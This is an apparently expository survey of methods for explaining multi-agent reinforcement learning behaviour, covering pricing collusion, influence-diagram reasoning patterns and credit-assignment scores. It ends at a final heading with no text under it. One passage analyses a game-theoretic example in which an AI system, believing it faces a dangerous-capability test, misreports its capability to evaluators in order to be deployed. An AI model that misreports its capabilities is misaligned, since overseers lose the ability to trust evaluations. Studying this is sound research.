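# Explaining an agent's action when the reason lies in another agent's behavior

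## What it means for a reason to lie in another agent

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Explaining why such a program acts as it does has become a research field, and most of the work concerns one program in surroundings that do not learn. But many programs now learn alongside others in games, robotics and markets. One of them may act as it does because of what another did, what the other is likely to do next, or something that happened while the two were learning together.

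Researchers have given this case little attention. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes interpretability in systems of several learning agents as "anecdotal". The gap matters most where interests conflict. A regulator may need to know whether pricing programs keep prices high by threatening to retaliate, and an investigator may need to know whether the sender of a message meant to mislead.

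### Agents, policies and equilibria

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives a more precise test, counting a system as an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block water in a useful place fails this test. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Formally, a policy π gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

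Agents share an environment when what happens next and the reward each agent receives depend on every agent's actions. The usual model is the stochastic game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines it by the number of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and a reward function for each agent. Both functions take every agent's action as input. In most such models the agents move simultaneously, so none can see what the others are choosing.

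An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given the other agents' actual policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper. That pair of policies is not an equilibrium, because the opponent would do better by switching to scissors.

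Two more terms come from the study of causation. An intervention sets an action or a policy by hand to see what changes, whereas observation only records what occurs together. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different, given what did happen. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use the example of a worker who may go to university before applying for a job. We are asking about an intervention if we ask how a worker would fare if someone made them go. If we know that this worker didn't go and ask how they would have fared by going, the question is counterfactual. It is harder to answer because the worker's decision is evidence about their temperament, which the answer has to take into account.

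### How other agents disappear into the environment

In a simple pricing game, two sellers each choose a High or Low price every period. Each earns 10 if both choose High and 6 if both choose Low. If only one chooses Low, that seller earns 15 and the other earns 2. If the game lasts only one period, Low earns more whatever the other seller does (15 rather than 10, or 6 rather than 2), so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose Low, although both would earn more if they both chose High.

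If one seller prices High at random in nine periods out of ten, the other earns an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 by pricing High and 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 6 = 14.1 by pricing Low. A learning algorithm needs only these average earnings to learn which price to set. A seller with no competitor would face the same mathematical problem and learn the same policy if the weather made trade good nine days in ten and the earnings were the same.

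The trick is general. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, writes it out for one "focal" agent in a game whose other players keep their policies fixed for an episode. With one other player, the focal agent's private version of the environment is

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π₂(b | s)

where a is the focal agent's action, b the other player's, P the transition function of the game and π₂ the other player's policy. Rewards average in the same way. The result is an ordinary one-agent problem, and Malenfant proves that it is exactly equivalent to the game: whatever policy the focal agent follows, its course through the states and its expected reward come out the same. Anyone who only wants a good policy loses nothing by the averaging.

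Summing over b loses information that an explanation needs. The other seller's choice becomes part of a number such as 9.2, and we can't tell from that number what would happen if the seller followed another rule. The averaged problem also holds only while the other agent's policy stays the same. When that agent learns, the same action in the same state starts to bring different rewards, and to the first agent the environment seems to change without cause. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that the environment itself need not have changed. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper stops being the best response when the opponent stops playing rock, even though the rules are the same.

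Methods for explaining single agents use the same picture. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain a choice by dividing the credit for it among the features of the state that the agent observes. Each feature's share is the average change in the probability of the action when that feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Their example is a self-driving car at a junction with a road sign. If the car follows the direction on the sign and ignores the distance, learning the direction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets none.

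Such an account can include a competitor's last price as another feature, alongside the level of demand. This adequately answers which observations moved the choice. But neither the competitor's rule nor the response a price cut would provoke is a feature of the state. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, encountered this limit in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers both cooperate and fight. In their preliminary trials, credit scores for individual unit movements were hard to interpret and, more seriously, gave no information about how the players dealt with one another.

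### Four things an explanation may point to

The simplest case is another agent's past action. Suppose a seller drops its price to Low today because a rival undercut it yesterday. The rival's action is on record, and the counterfactual is clear enough. We keep both sellers' policies fixed, change the rival's price yesterday to High, and check whether the first seller's price today changes too.

An explanation may instead point to the other agent's policy. A seller might price Low every period because its competitor prices High no matter what. The explanation is the rule rather than any single event, since any one of the competitor's High prices could have been Low without making the seller's policy a poor one. Hammond and colleagues' diagrams of games give each decision rule its own variable, separate from the action it produces. This lets them distinguish an intervention made after the agents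 have settled on their policies, when nobody adapts, from one that the agents know about beforehand and can adapt to. For example, forcing the competitor to price Low for one period, unannounced, tests how the seller reacts to an action, while announcing that the competitor will match every price cut from now on tests whether the seller's policy depends on the competitor's.

An agent's reason can also lie in the reply it expects to the action it is now choosing. For example, a seller may hold back from undercutting because it expects an undercut to start a price war. If nobody undercuts, the war never happens, and the record contains no event that an explanation could cite. The reason lies off-path, in a situation that would arise only if someone departed from normal play. It is also the seller's forecast, which may differ from the competitor's actual policy, since the seller may fear a retaliation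 that the competitor would never carry out. Economists call a stable state of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs about the others are correct along the path of play but may be false everywhere else.

Some methods already try to capture the expected reply. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a measure of the part of an action's effect that comes through the later choices of selected agents. Orner and colleagues explain a Diplomacy move by simulating the game with that move fixed and listing what the other powers most often do. Diplomacy players move simultaneously, so the others can't reply to a move until the next turn. The one-turn forecasts shown to participants in their study therefore give the moves the others were likely to make anyway.

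Finally, the reason may lie in an agent that was present during training but is gone by the time anyone asks for an explanation. The clearest cases are conventions, which are self-sustaining regularities that solve a coordination problem, though another regularity would have worked as well. Agents that train together pick up such conventions from one another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, policies that scored well together failed with partners trained separately. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to pair agents from independent training runs. If two agents each do well with their own training partners but badly with each other, the reason for their odd moves lies in their training partners rather than in the present state or the present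 partner.

These cases involve three separate things: what the agent reacted to, what it expected, and what shaped it in training. Knowing that an agent's policy fits another agent's policy doesn't settle what the agent expected or what shaped it. The agent may have a model of the other agent and use it to predict the other's likely reply when choosing an action. Or it may have no such model, and act as it does because acting that way earned more reward when the other agent was present. These two kinds of agent would behave alike as long as the other agent stayed the same.

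### Three sellers with one record

Suppose the pricing game is played in three separate markets, each with two sellers. All the sellers have priced High in every period so far, and demand has always been strong. One seller in each market is under investigation.

The demand-follower prices High whenever demand is strong and Low when it is weak. It pays no attention to its competitor.

The retaliator prices High as long as both sellers priced High in the previous period. After any undercut, it prices Low permanently. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

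The untested seller learned its policy alongside a training partner. The two happened to settle on High, and after that the seller never tried Low again.

To see what these policies do to a competitor, we need a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a seller multiplies profit for each period that it has to wait. A steady profit of 10 is then worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A competitor of the retaliator who undercuts gets 15 once and, from the next period on, can do no better than 6, which makes 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Staying at High is at least as good when

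10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, or δ ≥ 5/9. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) state the general rule in *Learning to Charge More*. The minimum δ is the gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutter's profit and the competitive profit, here (15 − 10)/(15 − 6). At a discount factor of 0.95, the threat is more than enough to deter undercutting. Staying at High is worth 200. Undercutting gains 5 at once but loses 4 in every later period, a loss worth 76 today, which reduces the total to 129. Two retaliators facing each other are therefore in equilibrium.

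Against a seller who prices High whatever happens, pricing Low in every period earns 15/(1 − 0.95) = 300, while pricing High earns 200. A competitor who knew the seller's policy would undercut at once and never stop. A competitor can exploit the demand-follower in the same way for as long as demand stays strong.

The same may be true of the untested seller, depending on how it was trained. Suppose it learned by Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a table of estimated long-run values, one for each price in each situation, and at every step updates only the entry it has just used. While both sellers price High, the entry for High climbs towards 200. The entry for Low stays where early training left it, say at 120. The true value of Low against a partner who always prices High is 300, and a single undercut followed by a return to High is worth 15 + 0.95 × 200 = 205. But the seller never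 prices Low, so it never corrects the 120.

Chica and colleagues prove that prices can stick in this way permanently if, when experimentation ends, each seller's table ranks High first in the situations that matter and its entry for Low is no higher than the value of pricing High forever. Both conditions can hold even when undercutting would be profitable. The same process can also lock sellers into the competitive price, depending on which prices they happened to try. The training partner therefore belongs in the explanation, because the entry for High would have fallen if the partner had undercut often enough in the early periods. What the untested seller would do after an undercut today depends on table entries that it has hardly used. Suppose that those entries also rank High first, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion, and that learning is now off.

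| Seller | Why it prices High | Its price after one undercut, demand still strong | Its price if demand turns weak | Competitor's best response at δ = 0.95, demand strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-follower | Demand is strong | High | Low | Always Low, worth 300 |
| Retaliator | Nobody has undercut | Low for good | High | Always High, worth 200 |
| Untested seller | High paid well in training, and it stopped trying Low | High | High | Always Low, worth 300 |

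The record shows none of these differences because it contains only one situation, strong demand after a period of High prices, in which all three policies agree. More periods of the same kind would not help. Dividing the credit among observed features also fails here. Beechey and colleagues fill in an unknown feature from the states that the agent actually visits. These sellers visit only one state, so the probability of High is 1 whether one knows the demand, the competitor's last price, both or neither, and every feature gets a score of zero for all three sellers. To tell the sellers apart, one could force an undercut, which would identify the retaliator, and impose weak demand, which would identify the demand-follower.

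The problem also arises beyond a toy example with two prices. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which two firms consider only the current period and cannot collude, openly or tacitly, yet prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels and then fall back. An outsider could not infer from those prices that either firm had learned to collude.

An auditor would have good reason to treat the three sellers differently, but the law gives limited help. Many jurisdictions outlaw only explicit agreements on price, as *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out, and none of these sellers has agreed to anything. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed defining collusion by the policies behind the prices. Under his definition, firms collude when they use a reward-punishment scheme,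 which keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable, so only the retaliator is suspect. Similarly, the literature on learned pricing agents calls high prices "genuine" collusion if such a scheme supports them and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable undercut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) takes up the dispute over this distinction. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts Harrington's definition with the view that high prices harm consumers whatever policy or learning process produced them.

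On that opposing view, the three sellers do equal harm today but still call for different remedies. A newcomer earns more by undercutting the demand-follower or the untested seller, so ordinary competition has a fair chance of lowering their prices. A newcomer who undercuts the retaliator ends up worse off, so the high price will probably last until someone changes the retaliator's policy. Switching learning back on and making the untested seller try Low again may be enough to bring its price down. That would not work on the demand-follower, because its price never depended on what it had learned about undercutting.

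## Classifying strategic reasons from the structure of a game

Anyone who knows the rules of a game can list a player's possible reasons for a move without watching a round. The list depends on what each player can see and on whose choices affect whose payoffs, both of which a diagram can record.

### Drawing the game

A multi-agent influence diagram, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2001, represents a game as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes, shown as circles, stand for facts that no agent chooses, such as the level of demand. Decision nodes are rectangles, and each belongs to one agent. Utility nodes are diamonds that represent an agent's payoffs, and an agent with several utility nodes receives their sum.

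An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the starting node when it chooses, though it may not use it. If no arrow runs from a node to the decision node, the agent has to choose without knowing that node's value.

A small example is the worker who may go to university before applying for a job. Hammond and colleagues draw this game with one chance node, the worker's temperament, which is either hard-working or lazy. The worker knows their temperament, so an arrow runs from it to the decision about university. Another arrow runs from that decision to the firm's hiring decision, because the firm's automated hiring system has information about the worker's education. No arrow runs from temperament to the hiring decision. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff,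 and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. Arrows therefore run to the worker's payoff from temperament and both decisions, and to the firm's payoff from temperament and the hiring decision.

### Four reasoning patterns

*On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) defines four reasoning patterns, each corresponding to certain paths in the diagram. Below, A is the agent whose decision we want to explain and B is another agent.

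A's decision has a *direct effect* if a path of arrows leads from it to A's payoff without passing through another decision. For example, someone who takes an umbrella stays dry without anyone else having to do anything.

In each of the remaining patterns, A's decision influences B's, because B sees the action or some consequence of it, and B's decision in turn affects A's payoff. The patterns differ in what makes B respond.

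In *manipulation*, A's decision also affects B's payoff by a path that doesn't pass through B's decision. Suppose a parent offers a child money for washing the car. The offer makes the job worth more to the child, and the parent gets a clean car. The term includes ordinary wage offers and doesn't imply anything underhand.

*Signaling* requires a fact that A knows, that matters to B, and that B can't infer from its other observations. The fact must also matter to A's own payoff, since otherwise A has no reason to act differently depending on it. The worker's decision about university meets all these conditions. The path runs from the decision back along the arrow to the worker's temperament, then forwards to the firm's payoff. If the firm could observe temperament, that would block the path, because the firm would learn nothing new from a degree. The pattern covers both true and false signals,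 so a definition of deception needs further conditions.

*Revealing-denying* covers cases where A controls how clearly B sees some fact, often without A knowing the fact. For example, the owner of a used car decides whether to let a buyer take it to a mechanic. The path goes from the owner's decision to the mechanic's report, back up an arrow to the car's condition, and on to the buyer's payoff. The arrows from the decision and the car's condition meet at the report, and a path of this shape carries information only if someone sees the node where the arrows meet or a node downstream of it. If A and B are the same person at different times, the pattern describes exploration, which means doing something now in order to know more later.

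### Ruling reasons out

An agent cares about a decision if, in at least one situation it might observe, two of its actions have different expected payoffs, given the other agents' policies. Pfeffer and Gal proved that if all agents ignore irrelevant information, every decision an agent cares about falls under at least one of the four patterns. Under that condition, an agent whose decision fits none of the patterns has no reason to choose one action over another. They call policies that ignore irrelevant information "well-distinguishing", and every game of this kind has at least one Nash equilibrium made up of such policies. They also proved a weaker converse, that where a pattern holds, some choice of payoffs and probabilities would make the agent care, although the actual ones may not.

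*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer 2012, first presented in 2008) turned the theorem into an algorithm. It checks each decision for the four kinds of path. If it finds none, it replaces the decision with a random choice and deletes the arrows into it. It then goes through the remaining decisions and deletes any arrow that brings an agent useless information, meaning information that doesn't help predict the agent's payoff once we know the agent's choice and everything else it sees. Because each deletion may break a path that another pattern needed, the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. To list all the patterns in a game, it keeps searching at each decision after it finds the first one.

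Antos and Pfeffer illustrate it with a card game. An announcer looks at a card, which is High, Medium or Low, and tells a guesser what it is, truthfully or not. The guesser wins $10 for naming the card correctly. The announcer gets $10 for a guess of High, $5 for Medium and $2 for Low, whatever the card is. A bettor, who has also seen the card, wins $10 for predicting the guess correctly, and the guesser sees this prediction before guessing.

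The announcer's payoff doesn't depend on the card, so the announcer has no reason to vary the announcement with it. The algorithm finds no pattern and turns the announcement into random noise, which the guesser can ignore. The bettor's winnings don't depend on the card either, so the guesser can't learn anything about the card from the bettor's prediction, and the algorithm deletes that arrow as well. This splits one game with 27 possible endings into two separate problems with nine endings each. With ten bettors, the original game would have 531,441 endings, and the simplified one would consist of eleven problems with nine endings each.

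The time needed to compute the patterns grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram, whereas no fast general method is known for computing a Nash equilibrium. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source Python library that can compute the patterns from a diagram.

Every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original, but the simplification can remove some of the original's equilibria. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives an example from a close variant of the card game, in which the announcer always says High and the guesser always believes it. Since the three cards are equally likely, the guesser is right a third of the time, and no other way of guessing would do better. The announcer earns $10 every time, instead of a little over $5 on average.

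In that equilibrium, the announcer's obvious reason for saying High is that the guesser will act on it. The analysis misses this reason because it assumes that the guesser ignores useless information. Antos and Pfeffer consider the assumption reasonable for computational agents but are less sure about people. It also seems doubtful for agents that learn by trial and error. Acting on the announcement does not lower the guesser's reward, so training on reward would not necessarily remove the behavior.

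### A client, a contractor and some advice

A longer example shows that one action can have many reasons. Antos and Pfeffer apply the algorithm to a two-stage principal-agent game. A client (the principal) offers a price for a task, and a contractor (the agent) chooses high or low effort. The contractor is of a good or a bad type, which the client can't see, and the bad type benefits more from low effort. The result of the first task affects the contractor's reputation, which the client considers when making the second offer.

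The contractor's choice of effort in the first stage falls under three patterns. It directly affects the contractor's payoff. It is also a signal, because a good contractor may work hard to show that it is good and so get a better offer next time. Finally, it can manipulate the client, because a bad contractor may work hard at first, collect a higher price as a result, and then put in less effort. If we know only that the contractor worked hard on the first task, all three patterns could explain why.

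The client's first offer falls under all four patterns. It costs money, and a higher price encourages effort. A moderate offer also helps the client find out the contractor's type, because a very high one would make both types work hard. The offer can also signal to the contractor what its current reputation is. A contractor has little reason to make an effort if it believes its reputation is either beyond repair or secure, so the client wants a contractor with a middling reputation to know this. Antos and Pfeffer wrote these interpretations themselves; the algorithm outputs only the patterns and the nodes involved.

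In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009), Antos and Pfeffer tested whether such an analysis helps people play. They had 18 people play a repeated version of the game in two sessions. In each round, each player received five colored chips that the other couldn't see. The client could give some to the contractor, who then spent chips to move across a board of 25 squares towards a goal. Clients scored points for the chips they kept and for how close the contractor came to the goal. Contractors were equally likely to be "goal-lovers", who scored for getting close, or "chip-lovers", who scored for chips they still held, and the client didn't know which. After each round, the same pair had a 90% chance of playing another.

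Half of the players in each session could ask for advice about a particular transfer or move. Clients who asked saw what they would give up in the transfer, how many points they would probably gain by letting the contractor move further, and how many they would probably gain in the next round because the transfer revealed more about the contractor's type. Contractors saw their score for the move and the likely gain from its effect on the client's beliefs about them. The program never recommended an action. It computed the numbers by modeling players as thinking only about the current round and choosing better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best.

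Antos and Pfeffer scored each player relative to the average for the roles that player had taken. The group with advice averaged 1.19 and the group without averaged 0.87, a difference of 37% that was significant at the 1% level. Raw scores were not generally higher with advice. The clearest gain was among clients with advice whose contractors had none. They averaged 605 points, while clients in every other combination averaged just under 300. Goal-lovers with advice did no better than those without, and did much worse when the client had advice too.

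The sample is small, and the advice to clients included a running estimate of the probability that the contractor was a goal-lover, which other clients had to work out for themselves. No group received a different kind of advice, so the experiment can't separate the value of the patterns from the value of the estimate. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the comparison group included people who had access to the advice and chose not to use it. If it did, part of the difference may reflect who chose to use the advice. The players used the patterns to choose their own moves, and nobody had to explain why another player had acted.

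### What a pattern leaves open

The patterns classify what an action can achieve, which may differ from what makes it a good choice. An action that has only a direct effect can therefore still have its reason in another agent's behavior. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each picks a side of the road without seeing what the other has picked. Neither decision affects the other, so manipulation, signaling and revealing-denying are all impossible and only direct effect remains. Yet the best side for each driver depends entirely on which side they expect the other to take.

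Koller and Milch's notion of strategic relevance covers this case. One agent's policy is relevant to another's decision if changing that policy alone could make the other's best choice no longer the best. In the test Hammond and colleagues describe, we add a node for the second driver's policy, with an arrow into that driver's decision, and hold fixed the first driver's decision and everything the first driver sees. If the new node is still connected to the first driver's payoff, as it is here, the policy is relevant. If the first driver can see that the other car has already moved to the left, that observation blocks the path, and the other driver's policy is no longer relevant. The test separates cases where a reason can lie in another agent's policy from cases where the other agent's action alone is enough.

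Both methods use only the shape of the diagram, so they can indicate dependencies that do not exist given the game's actual numbers. The single-period version of the pricing game has the same diagram as the two drivers' game, but Low is always the better price, so neither seller has to consider the other's policy.

The job market example has the same problem. Its diagram contains a signaling pattern even when a degree gives no information about a worker's temperament. Suppose half the workers are hard-working and the firm hires only graduates. A lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by going to university and 0 by staying away, and a hard worker who goes gets 4. Everyone therefore goes, and the firm can't tell the two types apart by their degrees. It still does best to hire graduates, since it gains 0.5 on average by hiring one and loses 0.5 by rejecting one. If university cost a lazy worker 6 instead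 of 2, the diagram would have the same paths, but only hard workers would go and a degree would be a reliable signal.

*Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about players who disclose information. In its example, a cautious player who can't predict the other compares the worst outcome in each direction and moves right, which leaves the other player with 2. The other player can earn 3 instead by disclosing information that gets the cautious player to move left. This works only if the disclosure raises the worst outcome on the left above the worst outcome on the right.

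To draw the game, the analyst must also know who sees what and whose decisions affect whom. If the analyst wrongly leaves out an arrow, a real reason may disappear from the list. Exact payoffs are unnecessary, as Antos and Pfeffer (2011) point out in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*. They imagine an intelligence agency that may contain two confederates working against it. Members whose positions could let them manipulate, signal or conceal deserve more suspicion, and the patterns also indicate which piece of information they might have falsified.

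Even a perfect diagram of the game leaves out how a particular agent came to play it as it does. The demand-follower, the retaliator and the untested seller play the same pricing game and can see the same things, so their diagrams are identical. The algorithm therefore lists the same patterns for all three, although only the retaliator would answer an undercut with low prices. For a trained network, the list gives reasons that would make sense of an action, but finding out which of them, if any, played a part in the network's behavior requires evidence about the network itself.

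### When agents have different games in mind

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption made so far that all agents agree on the diagram of the game. Each agent has its own diagram, a diagram of what it thinks the others believe, another of what it thinks they believe about its own beliefs, and so on. These diagrams form a tree with the true game at the root.

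In their main example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise. It reports either high or low capability, and the human, who can see the true level, decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. But the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. In the game it believes it is playing, the human can learn the capability level only from the report, and gets 1 for deploying a low-capability system and −5 for deploying a high-capability one.

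A system with these beliefs may always report low capability. One time in ten the report is false, and the human sees this and refuses to deploy. In the true game, an honest report would have led to deployment every time. The system's own diagram explains the false report. An analyst who had only the true diagram would find a manipulation pattern that favors honesty, since an honest report makes deployment worthwhile to the human. That analyst would have to treat the false report as a blunder.

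Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium predicts behavior poorly in such cases. It requires each agent to play a best response according to its own beliefs, but it doesn't require the other agents to look rational from that agent's point of view. The human is certain of the true game, so no policy for the imagined game, even a random one, lowers the human's expected payoff. But the system believes the human is playing the imagined game sensibly, so it has no reason to expect random behavior.

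They therefore cut the tree off at a finite depth, fix a policy at the bottom and work upwards, replacing an agent's beliefs at each level with its best response to them. In the example, they first suppose that the system thinks the human expects truthful reports. The system then expects the human to deploy only after a report of low capability, so it always gives one. The real human foresees this, checks the report against the system's true capability and deploys only if they match.

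The explanation assumes that the system thinks the human takes its reports at face value. In the imagined game, the system's payoff depends on deployment and is the same at either capability level, just as the announcer's payoff in the card game doesn't depend on the card. If the imagined human ignored useless information, they would ignore the report, and the four patterns would offer no reason for a false one. The analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the diagram that the system believes the human will trust its reports.

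## Scoring one agent's influence on another's action and on the outcome

To find out which possible reasons mattered in a given case, and how much, researchers change one thing, such as an observation or another agent's action, and record how much the result changes. Some scores measure the change in the probability of an agent's action, and others measure the change in the final reward. The same change can have a large effect on one and none on the other.

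### Dividing credit among observed features

Many of the scores build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties have a majority together and no party has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit for passing a law.

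The Shapley value is the only division that meets these four conditions. The shares add up to the whole payoff. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares. A player who never contributes gets nothing. If two games are combined, each player's shares in them are combined in the same way.

Beechey and colleagues score each observed feature by its Shapley value, treating the features as the players and the probability of the action as the payoff. Explaining an outcome is a separate task. In their example of the self-driving car, the road sign determines which way the car turns at the first junction, but it has no influence on the distance the car travels because the left and right routes are equally long.

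The scores also depend on what we assume about features that the agent is not shown. Suppose demand is strong half the time, and a well-informed competitor has always priced High before strong demand and Low before weak demand. If we know neither feature, we expect the demand-follower to price High with probability 0.5. If we fill in the missing feature from situations that occur, learning either that demand is strong or that the competitor priced High raises this probability to 1, because each reveals the other. Demand and the competitor's price therefore get 0.25 credit each, although the demand-follower ignores the price. If we instead draw the missing feature independently of the known one, demand gets 0.5 and the price gets nothing, but we have to consider combinations that never occur, such as strong demand after a Low price.

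A score doesn't show why the competitor's last price mattered, even when it correctly shows that it did. Suppose two sellers both price Low after the competitor prices Low. One was built to punish undercutting. The other has learned that the competitor prices Low when demand is about to fall. If the two policies give the same probabilities in every state, and the sellers visit the same states, every feature gets the same score for both, even though the first seller's reason is the competitor's conduct and the second's is the expected fall in demand.

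### Dividing an outcome among the members of a team

Cooperating agents often receive a single reward as a team, and that reward doesn't show how much each agent's action contributed. Working out each contribution is a related problem that researchers call credit assignment.

An early answer was to compare the team's result with what it would have been without the agent. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. In a later version, the difference reward, the agent's action is replaced by a default one:

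D_a = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, c_a))

Here u is the combination of actions the agents took in state s, u₋ₐ is that combination without agent a's action, and c_a is the default action.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this usually requires a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent, and that it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, avoids both difficulties. During training, a network called a critic sees the whole state and all the actions, and learns to estimate the team's expected future reward, Q. Each agent's score compares Q for what it did with the average over everything it might have done:

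A_a = Q(s, u) − Σ_u′ π_a(u′ | τ_a) · Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′))

where τ_a is what the agent has observed and done so far. The other agents' current actions stay fixed. In battles from the video game StarCraft, teams that learned from this score did better on average than teams trained by similar methods without it. Other researchers have used Shapley values for the same purpose, with the agents as the players. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this line of work to 2020 and notes that learning a value for so many possible coalitions tends to make training unstable.

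For example, two robots earn 10 if they lift a box together and nothing otherwise. Each lifts with probability 0.8, and this time both do.

- With waiting as the default action, each robot's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10.
- COMA's score for each robot is 10 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 2.
- Each robot's Shapley value is 5, because a robot adds 10 if it joins second and nothing if it joins first.

We can't use the three scores to find out why the second robot lifted. It may have seen the first one walk to the box and would otherwise have waited, or it may lift four boxes out of five whatever the other robot does. The scores are the same in both cases because they compare the rewards for different combinations of actions and leave out how one robot's behavior affects the other's. In a longer task, COMA's Q would also include the effects of teammates' later reactions, but only as part of a single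 total.

Shapley credit can hide differences between agents' roles. In *SHAQ* (2021), a method for training teams, all agents that act optimally get equal credit, whatever their roles.

We also can't tell which agent contributed from the policies and rewards alone. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes two systems, each with two agents that output 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one system the reward is the first agent's output, and in the other it is the second agent's. The policies and the distribution of rewards are the same in both systems, even though a different agent determines the reward in each. To tell the systems apart, we need to know how they turn actions into rewards, or at least have a record of which actions went with which rewards.

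### Finding the agents that matter most

Credit assignment was designed for training, but in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to explain a team that has already learned its policies. They define an agent's importance at a given moment as the change in the team's reward if that agent acts at random.

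Testing every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so the EMAI method trains a second set of agents. Each is paired with one member of the original team and decides at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. Training rewards them for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. A team member whose actions they rarely replace counts as important. The method needs only the original agents' observations and actions, so it works on agents whose internals are hidden.

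Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks, including StarCraft battles and simulated football. Randomizing the agent that EMAI rated most important changed the reward by 11% to 118% more than randomizing the agents that three other methods selected. The comparison somewhat favors EMAI because its training uses almost the same quantity as the test. In a battle of 27 units against 30, EMAI selected units on the flanks that were spreading out to half-encircle the enemy. Of 36 people who watched replays with the important agents marked, 75% found EMAI's choices closer to their own intuition than the alternatives, and 58% thought EMAI's choices helped to find flaws in a strategy.

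Such a score shows which agents the result depends on, but not why the units on the flanks spread out or whether they would have done so if their neighbors had not moved.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) comes closer to that question. It measures how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies, without using rewards. In its opening example, two players must both reach a star. When the first steps on a key that opens a lock, the second becomes much more likely to take the newly opened path.

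The main measure is how certain a teammate is about what to do. It equals the logarithm of the number of available actions minus the entropy of the teammate's policy, which measures uncertainty. With four possible moves, a teammate equally likely to make either of two moves scores 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and one certain of its move scores 2 bits. An action that takes the teammate from the first situation to the second therefore gets 1 bit of credit. Since the agents act simultaneously, the method updates the state one agent at a time and averages over different orders, as the Shapley value does. A second measure compares policies to see whether two agents would act alike in each other's positions.

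Selmonaj and colleagues call the results Intended Cooperation Values, but the calculation doesn't measure intention. The first player gets credit for opening the path even if the second has already decided to go another way, or if the first stepped on the key by accident.

In a foraging task, actions that made teammates more certain also tended to raise the team's expected reward. In a game of tag, however, approaching predators made the prey more certain, presumably because it had to flee, even as its prospects got worse. Someone who knows the task therefore has to judge whether greater certainty is good or bad for the agent concerned.

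### Comparing a policy with and without another agent's action

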